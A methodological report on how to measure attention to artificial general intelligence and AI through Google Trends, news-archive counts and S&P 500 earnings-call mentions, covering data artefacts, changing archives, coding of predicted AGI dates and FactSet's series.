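Evidence of how search interest in "artificial general intelligence" itself has changed over time is weak. No careful published series runs from before ChatGPT to late 2026 and states the place it covers, whether it tracks a search term or a topic, and when the data were downloaded. The available evidence is mostly vendors' estimates and news stories about a single month.

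Exploding Topics' *Artificial general intelligence*, a page from a company that sells trend data, listed a search volume of 13.6 million and growth of 700% in September 2025. Google Trends doesn't publish volumes, so the company must have used another source or its own model. At around the same time, Exploding Topics' *AI superintelligence* listed a volume of 2,900 for that phrase and growth of more than 99 times. The first volume is almost 4,700 times the second, which suggests that the company counted a broad group of searches in one case and an exact phrase in the other, though public interest in the two ideas may well differ too. The volumes are therefore unsuitable for a serious chart, and so are the growth figures, since a phrase that almost nobody used can grow 99-fold and remain very rare.

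Search Engine Journal reports that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, was the top trending search worldwide in Google's year-end list for 2025, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a rival chatbot, was sixth. Nothing about AGI made the top ten. Google ranks trending searches by growth rather than total searches, so a term with steady interest could be missing even if many people searched for it.

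In autumn 2026, after President Trump renamed AI, several journalists looked at searches for "super intelligence". *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 13 October that American searches for the phrase had tripled, while the rest of the world took no notice. Six weeks later, CNN's data analyst Harry Enten found that "artificial intelligence" had led "super intelligence" in every state over the previous month, and said that "basically nobody" was picking up the new name (described in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, Charles, 2026). Both reports can be true, because Cawley described growth while Enten compared levels, and a phrase that triples from a low base can still trail in every state. Enten's count of states also doesn't show the size of the lead, since a state won by 1% counts the same as one won by 99%.

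Neither report measures interest in AI far more capable than people. Some Americans may have wanted to know what the president was talking about. Others may have been looking for a website, because the administration had given the same name to a new search engine for government services, as Arcand (2026) reported on 29 September in *Trump Leans Into 'Super Intelligence' As Administration Launches New Search Engine*.

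There was also serious news about superintelligence that month, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), his post passed 100 million views within days. A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. A monthly chart for September 2026 would combine searches prompted by Coxon with those prompted by Trump.

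A daily chart could separate the effects of Coxon's resignation and Trump's renaming. Coxon resigned before 10 September, and Trump publicly called the term "artificial intelligence" inaccurate on 19 September, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). Searches that rose between those dates can't be a response to the renaming. For later in the autumn, comparing spellings and countries should help. British politicians also responded to Coxon's warning, but British people had less reason to search because of Trump's choice of words. A rise in "superintelligence" in both countries would therefore point to Coxon, and a rise in "super intelligence" in the United States alone would point to Trump. Searches may have risen again on 28 November, when Trump attacked a Fox News host for saying "artificial intelligence" on air (EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super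 Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026)).

### Jumps that may come from the data

On 5 June 2025 the Trends figures for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. They stayed high for eight weeks, then fell straight back to their earlier path of slow growth on 2 August, and nobody has established why.

The obvious events don't explain the rise well. The European Commission's AI Office opened a consultation on high-risk AI systems on 6 June, a day too late to have started it, and a consultation aimed at specialists seems unlikely to move worldwide searches. In July, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and the Trump administration published its AI plan. Those events may have pushed the figures higher, but they can't have started a rise that was already a month old. Someone who looked only at July's chart could easily have credited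 Grok with the whole increase.

The shape of the jump may be a better clue to its cause than the dates. Interest driven by news usually fades over days or weeks. A figure that jumps, stays up and then drops overnight looks more like something switched on and off, such as a change in Google's processing or a program that repeated the same searches. This is a guess, with no direct evidence for either explanation. Until there is some, an analyst should mark those eight weeks on any chart of AI risk and check that the conclusions hold without them.

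Faults in Google Trends can affect many terms at once. *Correcting the Signal*, a post by TickerTrends, which sells search data to investors, describes surges in mid-October 2025 that had the same shape and timing across unrelated terms, from consumer brands to new technologies. TickerTrends blames a change in Google's sampling or scaling. Its account needs confirmation because it was also advertising its own correction, but anyone can look for the pattern by charting a few unrelated words over the same dates.

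Djorno and colleagues report that in 2011, 2016 and 2022 Google updated how it collects searches and assigns them to places, and that it marks these updates on the Trends site. The January 2022 update matters most here. It reportedly raised figures compared with earlier data, so the periods before and after it aren't directly comparable. Researchers who use 2019 to 2021 as their "before ChatGPT" period could mistake part of that increase for an effect of ChatGPT. Starting in February 2022 avoids the problem but leaves only ten months of data from before ChatGPT's release.

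Since 2025 some analysts have worried that searches made by AI tools could inflate Google Trends figures. Google's AI Mode runs many searches to answer one question, so a single user's question could count many times if Trends included those searches. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, noticed that worldwide searches for "seo" (search engine optimisation) rose almost vertically in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of gradual change. It suspects that automated searches caused the rise.

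Google says Trends leaves out the internal searches made by AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. The agency doubts this but has no evidence beyond the odd-looking charts, so Google's statement is the better guide for those two products. The statement doesn't cover other companies' AI agents, some of which operate an ordinary web browser and may be hard to tell from a person. Google says it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity, but sometimes deliberately leaves such searches in the data so that the people behind them don't learn they've been detected. Nobody outside Google can check how many remain. Agents could raise the figure for AGI by looking it up, or lower it by searching for other things, such as shoes and flights, which adds to the total number of searches in the denominator.

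### Checks to run before trusting a spike

Most of these checks take a few minutes each. They are roughly in order of effort.

1. Widen the dates. Chart at least a year on either side of the spike where possible, to see whether the rise began before its supposed cause and whether the same thing happens every spring.
2. Switch to daily figures. ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday and Trends weeks begin on Sunday, so the "first week of ChatGPT" in a weekly chart includes three days before it existed. Charts of 30 days or more use UTC, which puts an evening event in California on the following day.
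3. Chart an unrelated term over the same dates. Rogers suggests "weather", which people search for constantly. If "weather", "pizza" and "AGI" all jump together, the cause is almost certainly in the data. If the unrelated terms all dip while "AGI" stays level, total searches have probably grown.
4. Read the related queries, which Trends lists below the chart. For "AGI", entries about tax forms give the problem away. For "super intelligence", the thing to look for is how many entries mention Trump or a government website.
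5. Repeat the chart for another country. A tax season or a presidential order should show up mainly in the United States, while a new AI model should raise searches in many places.
6. Download the chart again on several different days, and save every file with its date and settings. If the spike moves or shrinks by half, it was mostly sampling error. If it survives ten downloads, it may still be an artefact, because automated searches and changes in Google's collection would appear in every sample.
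7. Look for the same spike in data that Google doesn't produce. Wikipedia publishes the actual number of daily views for each article, so a real surge of curiosity about AGI should also show up in views of its article on the subject. Automated programs visit Wikipedia too, but they are unlikely to start and stop on the same days as a fault in Google's sampling.

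## Counting AGI in news archives

News counts are easier to correct than search figures because an analyst can usually read the articles being counted. Their main weakness is that archives keep gaining and losing outlets, and the effect on the count can look exactly like a change in what journalists write.

### Building a monthly share

A count describes only the outlets it includes. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) used 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, because most people get their news from the open web rather than from paywalled papers. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) used only the *New York Times*, because no other archive of writing for a general audience goes back as far. The choice of outlets can affect the findings. According to *Landscape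 of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), one earlier study of the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* found an increasingly critical tone towards AI, while another, which covered news agencies and a longer period, found mostly positive reporting.

The list of outlets should stay the same for the whole period. *Reap the Wild Wind* (2024), a study of sudden bursts of news coverage, took 1,187,607 articles from the same three American newspapers for 1996 to 2016 and kept only the news and editorial sections. For AGI, a simple rule is to include only outlets with articles in the archive every month. This excludes news sites founded since ChatGPT, some of which cover little but AI, so the results describe established outlets and not the whole press.

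News archives often hold several copies of the same story, because agencies sell it to many papers and sites such as MSN republish other outlets' work. Of the 15,539 pages Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved, 4,827 (31%) were complete or near-complete duplicates. Removing copies gives a better measure of how much journalists wrote, while keeping them comes closer to measuring how much readers could have seen. Either choice is defensible, but it has to apply to both the AGI articles and the total. If an analyst removes copies only from the AGI articles, their share of the total will fall whenever newspapers start buying more agency stories.

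She then divides the number of articles that contain the term by the total number the same outlets published that month. For that total, she needs an archive that reports it or one she can download in full.

The last decision is how prominent a mention has to be for an article to count. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers for AI and found 318 articles. After reading the articles, they judged that only 74 were really about AI. One rejected article, about Swedish defence, mentioned AI once, in a list with cyber security, communication and robotics.

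Counting only headlines removes most passing mentions, and headlines are easy to collect. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 of them from August 2024 to July 2025. But editors may avoid an abbreviation that many readers don't know, so a headline count of "AGI" would probably start too low and then rise as the term became familiar. Searching the start of each article is a compromise. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian reporting on farmers' protests, kept the first 100 words because journalists usually put the essential information there. It is safest to count headlines, openings and whole articles separately and check whether the three counts rise and fall together.

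Whole-article counts can also pick up text from outside the article. If a news site adds an "AI" link to its menu in 2023, a program that searches the whole page will count every article on the site from then on, including recipes and match reports. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,525 pages on which AI appeared only outside the article.

### How a growing archive produces a false rise

In the invented archive below, every outlet publishes the same number of articles each month from 2022 to 2026, and the same number of them contain "AGI". The only change is that the archive adds a group of technology sites in 2023 and a group of local news sites in 2025.

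| Articles per month | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original newspapers: all / with "AGI" | 20,000 / 40 | 20,000 / 40 | 20,000 / 40 |
| Technology sites: all / with "AGI" | – | 5,000 / 150 | 5,000 / 150 |
| Local sites: all / with "AGI" | – | – | 25,000 / 10 |
| Whole archive: all / with "AGI" | 20,000 / 40 | 25,000 / 190 | 50,000 / 200 |
| Share, whole archive | 0.20% | 0.76% | 0.40% |
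| Share, original newspapers | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The raw count rises fivefold. Dividing by all articles doesn't correct for the added outlets, because they mention AGI at different rates from the old ones. The share nearly quadruples when the archive adds technology sites, then falls by almost half when it adds local sites. A reader could easily mistake this for a boom in AGI talk followed by disillusionment. Only the fixed list of newspapers shows that the amount of AGI talk didn't change.

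*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) covers company annual reports rather than news. The number of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025, a 23-fold increase. The collection also grew, from about 1,000 reports to 1,561, so the share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%. Most of the increase was real, but the raw count overstates it by about half.

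AI-generated articles may be adding to the archives. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran news articles through software that tries to detect machine-written text, and found ten times as many fully AI-generated articles at local news agencies as before ChatGPT. Such detectors make mistakes, and a tenfold rise from a low base may still be a small number. But if the extra articles are mostly routine reports on weather and sport, they increase the total number of articles and so lower the share that mention AGI.

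Old articles also disappear, which makes recent coverage look heavier. Karanouh (2023) began collecting headlines from Google News for *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, but noticed that it listed at most 20 articles a day for dates more than two months old and about 150 a day for recent dates. Steady coverage would have appeared to rise more than sevenfold. Karanouh switched to a commercial news service.

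The same problem probably affects studies that take links from an archive and then download the articles from the live web. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had 178,172 links to articles from six countries but could retrieve only 17.5% of them. The rest had vanished or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Older pages have had more time to disappear, so the surviving sample probably over-represents recent months. An analyst can avoid this bias by taking the trend from the archive's own index and using the downloaded text only to check what the articles are about.

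### The main archives compared

| Archive | Coverage | What an analyst gets | Main risk to a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Online news worldwide, in many languages | Free shares over time and links to articles | The list of sources keeps growing, and over two weeks of mid-2025 are missing |
| Media Cloud | Online news, with lists of outlets by country | Free counts and links, but no article text | Lists of outlets can change |
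| ProQuest | Newspapers and magazines licensed to libraries | Full text of many titles | Titles start and stop on different dates, and subscriptions vary |
| Factiva | Licensed newspapers, news agencies and trade press | Full text of many titles | As for ProQuest, with many agency copies |
| One newspaper | A single newsroom, sometimes over decades | Anything from full text to titles only | One newsroom's habits |

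GDELT is the quickest archive to use. According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, its timeline shows the percentage of all monitored coverage, in every language, that contains a phrase anywhere in the article. This percentage is awkward to use for an English abbreviation because it falls whenever GDELT adds many Turkish or Chinese sites. GDELT monitored only 65 languages when that page appeared.

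GDELT's timelines can cover long periods, but its lists of the underlying articles include only the last three months of the period requested, according to the GDELT Project's *DOC 2.0 Updates*. *Data Sources*, an online reference to GDELT's tools, gives a limit of 250 articles per request. An analyst who wants older articles therefore has to request short periods one at a time. Even then, a common term will exceed 250 articles on a busy day, and the list will stop there. Counting the listed articles would understate the peaks that follow a big announcement, so the timeline is the better source for the trend.

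Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, also reports that one of GDELT's main databases, which records the people, places and themes in each article, has no data from the evening of 14 June 2025 to the early hours of 2 July. More than half of June is missing, so a raw monthly count would show a false drop. Klimin rebuilt 281,620 records from web archives, but these are only about 14% of the expected volume, too few for complete counts. The fault interrupted the collection of articles, so the same dates are worth checking in GDELT's other tools.

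News archives of similar size can draw on very different websites. In *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, El Ouadi and Beskow (2026) compared GDELT with Common Crawl News, a free archive of pages gathered from news sites. For the first half of 2023, the two held 96 million and 104 million articles, but only 5.4% of their websites appeared in both. GDELT's ten largest sources included MSN and Yahoo News, which republish other outlets' articles. Common Crawl News included more than 92,000 pages from the shoe company Nike. Analysts could therefore get different AGI trends from the two archives without making a mistake.

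Media Cloud makes it easier to keep the list of outlets constant. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) describes how media scholars have curated its country lists over many years. *Learning from pandemics* (2021), which tracked coverage of Covid-19, gave the names and ID numbers of the lists it used, including one of 271 national American outlets. Anyone can look up those lists, but they may have changed since, so an analyst should save a copy of any list used. Allaham and colleagues took links from GDELT and kept only those from sites on a Media Cloud list of 1,064 English-language outlets, which removed aggregators and press release distributors.

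Licensed archives are better for reading and coding articles, but Klimin notes that their usable coverage depends on which publications the licence includes. Two universities with different licences can therefore get different totals from the same query on the same day. Among individual newspapers, the *Guardian* offers its article text through a public tool, while the *New York Times* archive tool gives only information such as titles and dates.

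A saved Media Cloud list is the best starting point for a series on AGI, and a licensed archive is useful for reading samples. A single long-running newspaper is useful for the history before 2022.

### Coverage of AI before and after ChatGPT

Coverage of AI was rising long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph for relevance, discarded the irrelevant ones and calculated the share of each year's articles that mentioned AI. That share was lowest in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Among AI articles, the share that discussed losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s. That finding rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, but it shows that some AGI-like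 worries appeared in the press before ChatGPT.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) has the longest recent series that measures coverage as a share of articles. It covers 387,051 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025. The share containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% to 7.70%, especially sharply after 2022. Shen counted "AI" only in capitals, to avoid the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai", and left out "LLM" because it is also a law degree.

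The two terms could appear anywhere in an article and refer to separate subjects. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics, read 20 from each, and found almost nothing on the risks of AI in four topics. Words like "risk", "fear" and "crisis" are common in a financial newspaper, so the series is strong evidence that AI took up more of the *Journal* but weaker evidence that coverage of AI's risks grew. The series is also slightly unreliable for dating a rise, because Shen dated each article by its last update.

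Ryazanov and colleagues made the most direct comparison, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles about AI per month rose about 6.4-fold, from 132 to 842. The tenfold rise reported in the paper's abstract doesn't match these averages. The average number of mentions of AI per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8.

Some of the increase in articles may come from the researchers' use of Google Search, which shows signs of favouring recent pages. They acknowledge this but doubt that it seriously affected their results. Only about 1% of their Fox News articles dated from before ChatGPT. Fox may have ignored AI until then, or Google may have been worse at finding its older articles. Because the researchers collected only articles that matched AI keywords, they could not calculate these as a share of all articles. The sixfold rise is still too large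 to dismiss, though its exact size deserves little weight.

Their analysis of danger is more informative. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or an attack. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that increase is expected, because an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to include one about danger. But danger-related labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which article length can't explain. The later period includes the open letters and warnings of spring 2023.

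Much of this concern was about AI that already existed. Ryazanov and colleagues read a sample of the danger-related sentences and found that the growth came largely from dangers of particular uses, such as fraud, and from vague threats. The Swedish study had a similar result. Of its 74 opinion articles, 31 dealt with short-term risks, such as faulty facial recognition, and 11 with long-term ones, including the extinction of humanity. Articles on short-term risks also increased much more after ChatGPT than those on long-term risks. These counts are small, however, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles.

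Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found a similar balance in 27 countries. Existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or the loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that described some harm from AI, or about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles on AI in the study. The researchers had started with 1.2 million links from January 2022 to October 2024, but they removed unsuitable sites and failed to download most of the rest. Existential risk is also a different subject from AGI, since an article can welcome AGI, or worry about AI that falls well short of it.

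### The missing count of AGI

Ryazanov and colleagues also counted articles that mentioned AGI in some form, and found 15 before ChatGPT's release and 100 after. In each period, these were about 1.9% of the articles on AI. Readers of these sites were therefore far more likely to come across the term after the release, but only because the sites published so much more about AI.

The comparison is rough because the first period has only 15 articles. Allowing for sampling error, the change in AGI's share of AI coverage could be anywhere from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 80%. The researchers were surprised by the result and noted that they would have missed any article that discussed AGI without mentioning AI. Their data end in May 2023.

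There is no reliable published count of "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the news that runs from before ChatGPT to late 2026. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) observes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly limited, partly because the subject became prominent so recently. Anyone who needs the figure will have to produce it, and these queries would be a reasonable basis:

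| Series | Query |
|---|---|
| Full phrase | "artificial general intelligence" |
| Abbreviation | AGI, excluding articles with "adjusted gross income", "IRS" or "Alamos Gold" |
| Superintelligence | "superintelligence", "superintelligent", "super intelligence" or "super-intelligence" |
| Plainer words | "human-level AI" or "human-level artificial intelligence" |
| Combined | Any of the above, counting each article once |
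| Control | "weather" |

1. Save a list of national American outlets from Media Cloud and keep those with articles in every month from January 2019 to the present. Make a similar British list, to help separate AGI from American tax.
2. Run each query for each month, and record the total number of articles from the same outlets.
3. Chart the shares separately, so that a switch from the full phrase to the abbreviation shows up.
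4. Compare each series with the control, as with Google Trends, to catch changes in the archive.
5. Read a random sample from each quarter to estimate precision, and note whether AGI is in the headline, the main subject or a passing mention. For "superintelligence", split the samples at President Trump's renaming order.
6. Publish the queries, the list of outlets and the date of the download. Repeat the download some months later, because archives sometimes add old articles.

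The "AGI" query will miss a few relevant articles, such as one on how the tax authority is preparing for AGI, but it should exclude far more irrelevant ones.

### Coding articles for stance and predicted date

All these queries check only whether a word occurs. The summary of *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026), a February article in the *Atlantic*, mentions predictions that an all-powerful AI would arrive that year. The article adds one to a count of "AGI" whether Wong accepts those predictions or ridicules them.

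To find out what articles say about timing, someone has to read them and record it. These five invented articles from 2026 all contain "AGI":

| Article | Whose prediction | When AGI arrives | The writer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business report | A company's chief executive | By 2029 | Reports it |
| 2. Profile of the same executive | The chief executive | By 2029 | Disputes it |
| 3. Interview | A professor | About 2060 | Reports it |
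| 4. Essay | The essayist | Never | Own view |
| 5. Column | The columnist | "Nowhere in sight" | Own view |

Suppose a coder finds five articles that mention AGI. Two report the same executive's prediction of 2029, one reports a prediction of 2060, one quotes a person who says "never", and one is a column with no date. The median prediction depends on how she handles these answers. If she lists every date, the median is 2029. If she counts each person once, it is about 2045, the midpoint of 2029 and 2060. If she also counts "never" as later than any date, it becomes 2060. This last figure is the best summary of the predictions, because people who think AGI will never arrive have given an answer too. The column can't be included in the median, but she can still record that it treats AGI as distant.

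The coding sheet also needs the date of publication, since "within ten years" meant 2026 in an article from 2016. It should have a separate entry for claims that AGI has already arrived, such as Jensen Huang's, and a note of what the speaker means by AGI. Without that note, forecasts about an AI that can build a company will be averaged with forecasts about an AI that can do everything people can.

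Two people should code part of the sample independently, because readers often disagree. Ryazanov and colleagues' two coders agreed on more than 75% of the sentences about danger, but on only 60 to 65% of those describing AI in human terms. The researchers attributed the lower agreement to the coders' backgrounds in computer science and social science. Stated years should be easier to code because they appear in the text, but whether a writer endorses a prediction will often be a matter of judgement.

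Dates for AGI are likely to be rare, so the first reading should aim to miss as few as possible. Fast and Horvitz tested how many of their three workers had to notice a subject before it counted. For military uses of AI, accepting one worker's vote found every relevant paragraph in their test set, with a precision of 81%. Requiring two votes raised precision to 100% but missed 41% of the relevant paragraphs. For AGI dates, it makes sense to accept anything one reader flags and then check the flagged articles by hand.

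An AI model can do most of the reading if people check its work. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o in their global study and measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.82 at recognising articles that described an effect of AI, but only 0.60 at sorting harms into categories, although two human coders had agreed almost perfectly on the same material. The researchers reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant cases.

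Newer models may well do better. Shen used GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reader, compared its judgements with hand coding and re-examined every disagreement. This method suits AGI dates, provided the hand-coded sample includes articles from every year, because a model that understands the language of 2026 may misread an article from 2019.

Coded dates would still come from the people journalists choose to quote. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research that found the ten most cited AI scholars in Britain and the United States received 70% of the media space given to such experts. If the same is true of AGI predictions, two or three well-known people could move the yearly median by changing their minds. An analyst should therefore publish the number of different people behind each year's figure.

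## Counting AI on earnings calls

The number of earnings calls barely changes, because nearly all S&P 500 companies hold one a quarter. A count of calls that mention a term therefore can't rise just because an archive has added sources, which is the main problem with news archives. The best-known series is FactSet's count of calls that contain the term "AI", which its analyst John Butters publishes near the end of each reporting season. Counting calls that mention AGI or superintelligence requires a separate search.

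### FactSet's series

Butters searches the transcript of every S&P 500 earnings call held within a window of about three months and counts the calls that mention "AI" at least once. Each count is labelled by the quarter that companies are reporting on, and they hold the calls after that quarter ends. The calls labelled Q4 2024, for example, took place between 15 December 2024 and 14 March 2025, so they include reactions to DeepSeek, whose chatbot drew widespread attention that January. Anyone comparing the counts with events should use the dates of the calls.

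| Quarter | Calls with "AI", as first published | Later figures | Last day searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 177 | – | 7 September 2023 |
| Q2 2024 | 210 | 212 | 13 September 2024 |
| Q4 2024 | 241 | 243, then 247 | 14 March 2025 |
| Q1 2025 | 210 | 218 | 4 June 2025 |
| Q2 2025 | 287 | 292 | 5 September 2025 |
| Q3 2025 | 306 | 314 | 4 December 2025 |
| Q4 2025 | 331 | 334 | 11 March 2026 |
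| Q1 2026 | 337 | – | 11 June 2026 |

The growth was uneven. Butters (2023), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Q2 Earnings Calls*, found "AI" on 177 companies' calls, and a year later Butters (2024) found it on 210. Butters (2025), in *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Have Cited “AI”*, shows that the count was nearly flat over the first three quarters of 2024, at 214, 212 and 212. The count jumped at the end of that year, then fell by 14% in Q1 2025, with declines in eight of the S&P 500's 11 sectors.

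Tariffs may explain that fall. The same season, FactSet found "tariff" or "tariffs" on 452 calls, the most in ten years, and some managers may have talked about tariffs instead of AI. This is only a guess from the timing, but the AI count recovered the next quarter as the tariff count dropped to 357. Butters reports that ten of the 11 sectors contributed to the recovery, led by financial companies (19 more calls), industrial companies (14) and makers of consumer staples (11). Information technology companies could add little, because 94% had already mentioned AI the quarter before.

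By early 2026 the share of calls mentioning AI had stopped rising. The 337 calls in Q1 2026 were a record, but Butters had searched 498 transcripts, up from 485 for the previous quarter, and the share slipped from 68.2% to 67.7%. Butters also compares the 337 with a five-year average of 164. That average includes quarters from before ChatGPT, so the comparison makes the latest quarter look more exceptional than it was.

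No matching figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 are readily available. Counts from the middle of a season are a poor substitute, because the companies that report early differ from those that report late. *84% of S&P 500 companies have beaten earnings estimates this quarter* (Estrada, 2026) described the themes of the Q1 calls on 5 May, with about a third of the season still to come. In October, Microsoft, Meta and IBM reportedly switched from "AI" to "SI" in their earnings releases (24/7 Wall St., *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"*, 2026). If managers do the same on calls, a search for "AI" in late 2026 will miss some relevant calls.

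### Why the past figures keep changing

Every revision in the table is upward, probably in part because of late calls. Butters published the first Q2 2025 figure on 5 September, but FactSet's window for that quarter ran until 14 September, so a few companies had yet to report. Late calls can't explain the revisions to Q4 2024, because *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2025) had already covered calls to the end of the window. A few transcripts may have arrived late, and another likely cause is a change in the companies themselves.

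Butters applies the current list of index members to all earlier quarters, so changes in membership can alter past counts. For example, if 20 companies replace 20 others, and 15 of the newcomers but only nine of the departing companies mentioned "AI" in a past quarter, the count for that quarter rises by six. Companies usually join the S&P 500 after growing in value, and during an AI boom many of the fastest growers are likely to be in AI. Replacing old members with new ones would then raise past counts and make later growth look smaller.

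Using today's members is a reasonable way to study how the companies that now dominate the market came to talk about AI, but finding out what America's largest companies were talking about in 2019 requires the 2019 list of members. An analyst should at least avoid mixing figures published at different times. Between Q1 and Q2 2025, the count rose by 37% using the first published figure for each quarter (210 and 287), but by 32% using the revised Q1 figure of 218, as Butters does in his comparison.

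### Calls counted once, mentions counted every time

FactSet's series counts the calls that mention AI, so it doesn't register when companies that already mention AI talk about it more. Reuters' *Companies double down on AI in June-quarter analyst calls* (July 2023) reported that the S&P 500 companies that had led the discussion earlier in the year talked about AI even more on their latest calls.

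A term frequency picks up that kind of increase. For Reuters' *'AI' stays front-and-center on quarterly conference calls* (2024), journalists analysed the S&P 500 calls held in January 2024. They found an average of 3.5 mentions of "AI" per call, up from 3.3 at the same point in the previous season. The share of calls with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" rose from 34% to 38%. A simple equation connects the two measures:

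mentions per call = share of calls with a mention × mentions on each of those calls

Dividing 3.5 by 0.38 gives an average of about 9.2 mentions per call that had any, and dividing 3.3 by 0.34 gives about 9.7 for the previous season. These figures are approximate because the share also includes calls that used only the full phrase. Still, the overall average seems to have risen because more companies brought up AI, while those that did so mentioned it about as often as before.

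A few companies account for much of the total. Reuters counted 53 mentions on Alphabet's call, 52 on Microsoft's and 51 on that of the software company ServiceNow. If mentions fell on calls at random, with an average of m per call, the share of calls with at least one would be

1 − e^(−m)

If AI mentions were spread at random across companies, an average of 3.5 would mean that about 97% of companies mentioned AI at least once. The actual share was 38%, so most companies did not mention AI, while a minority mentioned it repeatedly.

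The formula also shows why a document frequency flattens out as talk increases:

| Average mentions per call | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with at least one mention, if spread at random | 39% | 63% | 86% | 98% | 99.97% |

If mentions were spread randomly across calls, doubling the average per call from 0.5 to 1 would raise the share of calls that mention "AI" by 24 percentage points, while doubling it from 4 to 8 would add only about two. Real mentions cluster in certain calls, so the share approaches 100% more slowly. In Q1 2026, 71 information technology calls mentioned "AI", which was 97% of the sector's total and all but about two of its calls. The share was 92% for financial companies and about 56% for the rest of the index, so FactSet's count could still rise, but mainly through companies that have less to do with the technology.

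Other subjects have come up on more calls in a quarter than AI has. Tariffs were mentioned on 452 calls, about 90% of the index, but on only 238 two quarters later. Mentions of "inflation" fell from 411 calls in Q2 2022 to 220 in Q1 2026, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). A high count can fall quickly once investors' concerns shift.

A single company can noticeably change the total number of mentions. Bloomberg counted a record 1,788 mentions of "AI" on Q4 2024 calls by companies in the Stoxx Europe 600 index, about a fifth more than a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Chatter Hits Record on European Earnings Calls Across Sectors*. The Finnish phone company Elisa went from seven mentions to 37, which was about a tenth of the overall increase of roughly 300. The German software company SAP accounted for 81 mentions.

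By August 2026, mentions of AI may have been growing much faster than the share of calls that mentioned it. In Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026), mentions were about 2.7 times the previous year's level. The headline doesn't give the list of terms or the number of calls, so the figure is weak evidence. But one would expect such a rise if companies that had mentioned AI in passing began to discuss it at length.

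Anyone building a series should publish both measures and the median number of mentions per call, because a few companies that mention AI very often have little effect on the median.

### Managers' remarks and analysts' questions

Managers prepare their presentation before the call, so any mention of AI in it is their choice. Analysts choose the subjects in the question-and-answer session that follows, so a manager who talks about AI there may only be answering out of politeness.

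FactSet's count doesn't separate executives' mentions of AI from analysts'. Bloomberg's article reports that technology executives and the analysts who cover them talk about AI the most, but it gives a single total for everyone on the calls. Either series could rise because analysts ask more questions about AI, even if what executives volunteer doesn't change.

Most transcripts label each speaker, so researchers can count AI mentions separately in prepared remarks, analysts' questions and managers' answers. The prepared remarks usually end when the operator announces the first question. It also helps to record whether each answer followed a question that mentioned AI, because a company that mentions AI only when asked about it has shown no more than that it is willing to respond.

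Transcripts need cleaning before counting. One online transcript of FactSet's own earnings call repeats part of the operator's introduction under a second speaker label. If a repeated passage mentions AI, it inflates the count of mentions but not the count of calls. When the counts are split by speaker, errors in speaker labels also matter, because a question wrongly credited to the chief executive goes into the wrong series.

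### Promises of productivity

Economists at several branches of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have examined what managers say about AI in addition to counting words. The largest of these studies, the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), covers about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025.

The researchers first used a program to extract every sentence with a word related to productivity, such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. Because this also caught irrelevant uses, such as a "productive meeting", they then used a language model, Qwen3-3B, to discard passages that weren't about the company's productivity. That left 910,955 sentences, or fewer than two per call on average. They also used the model to label whether each remaining passage involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling,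 and whether the speaker meant the past, the present or the future.

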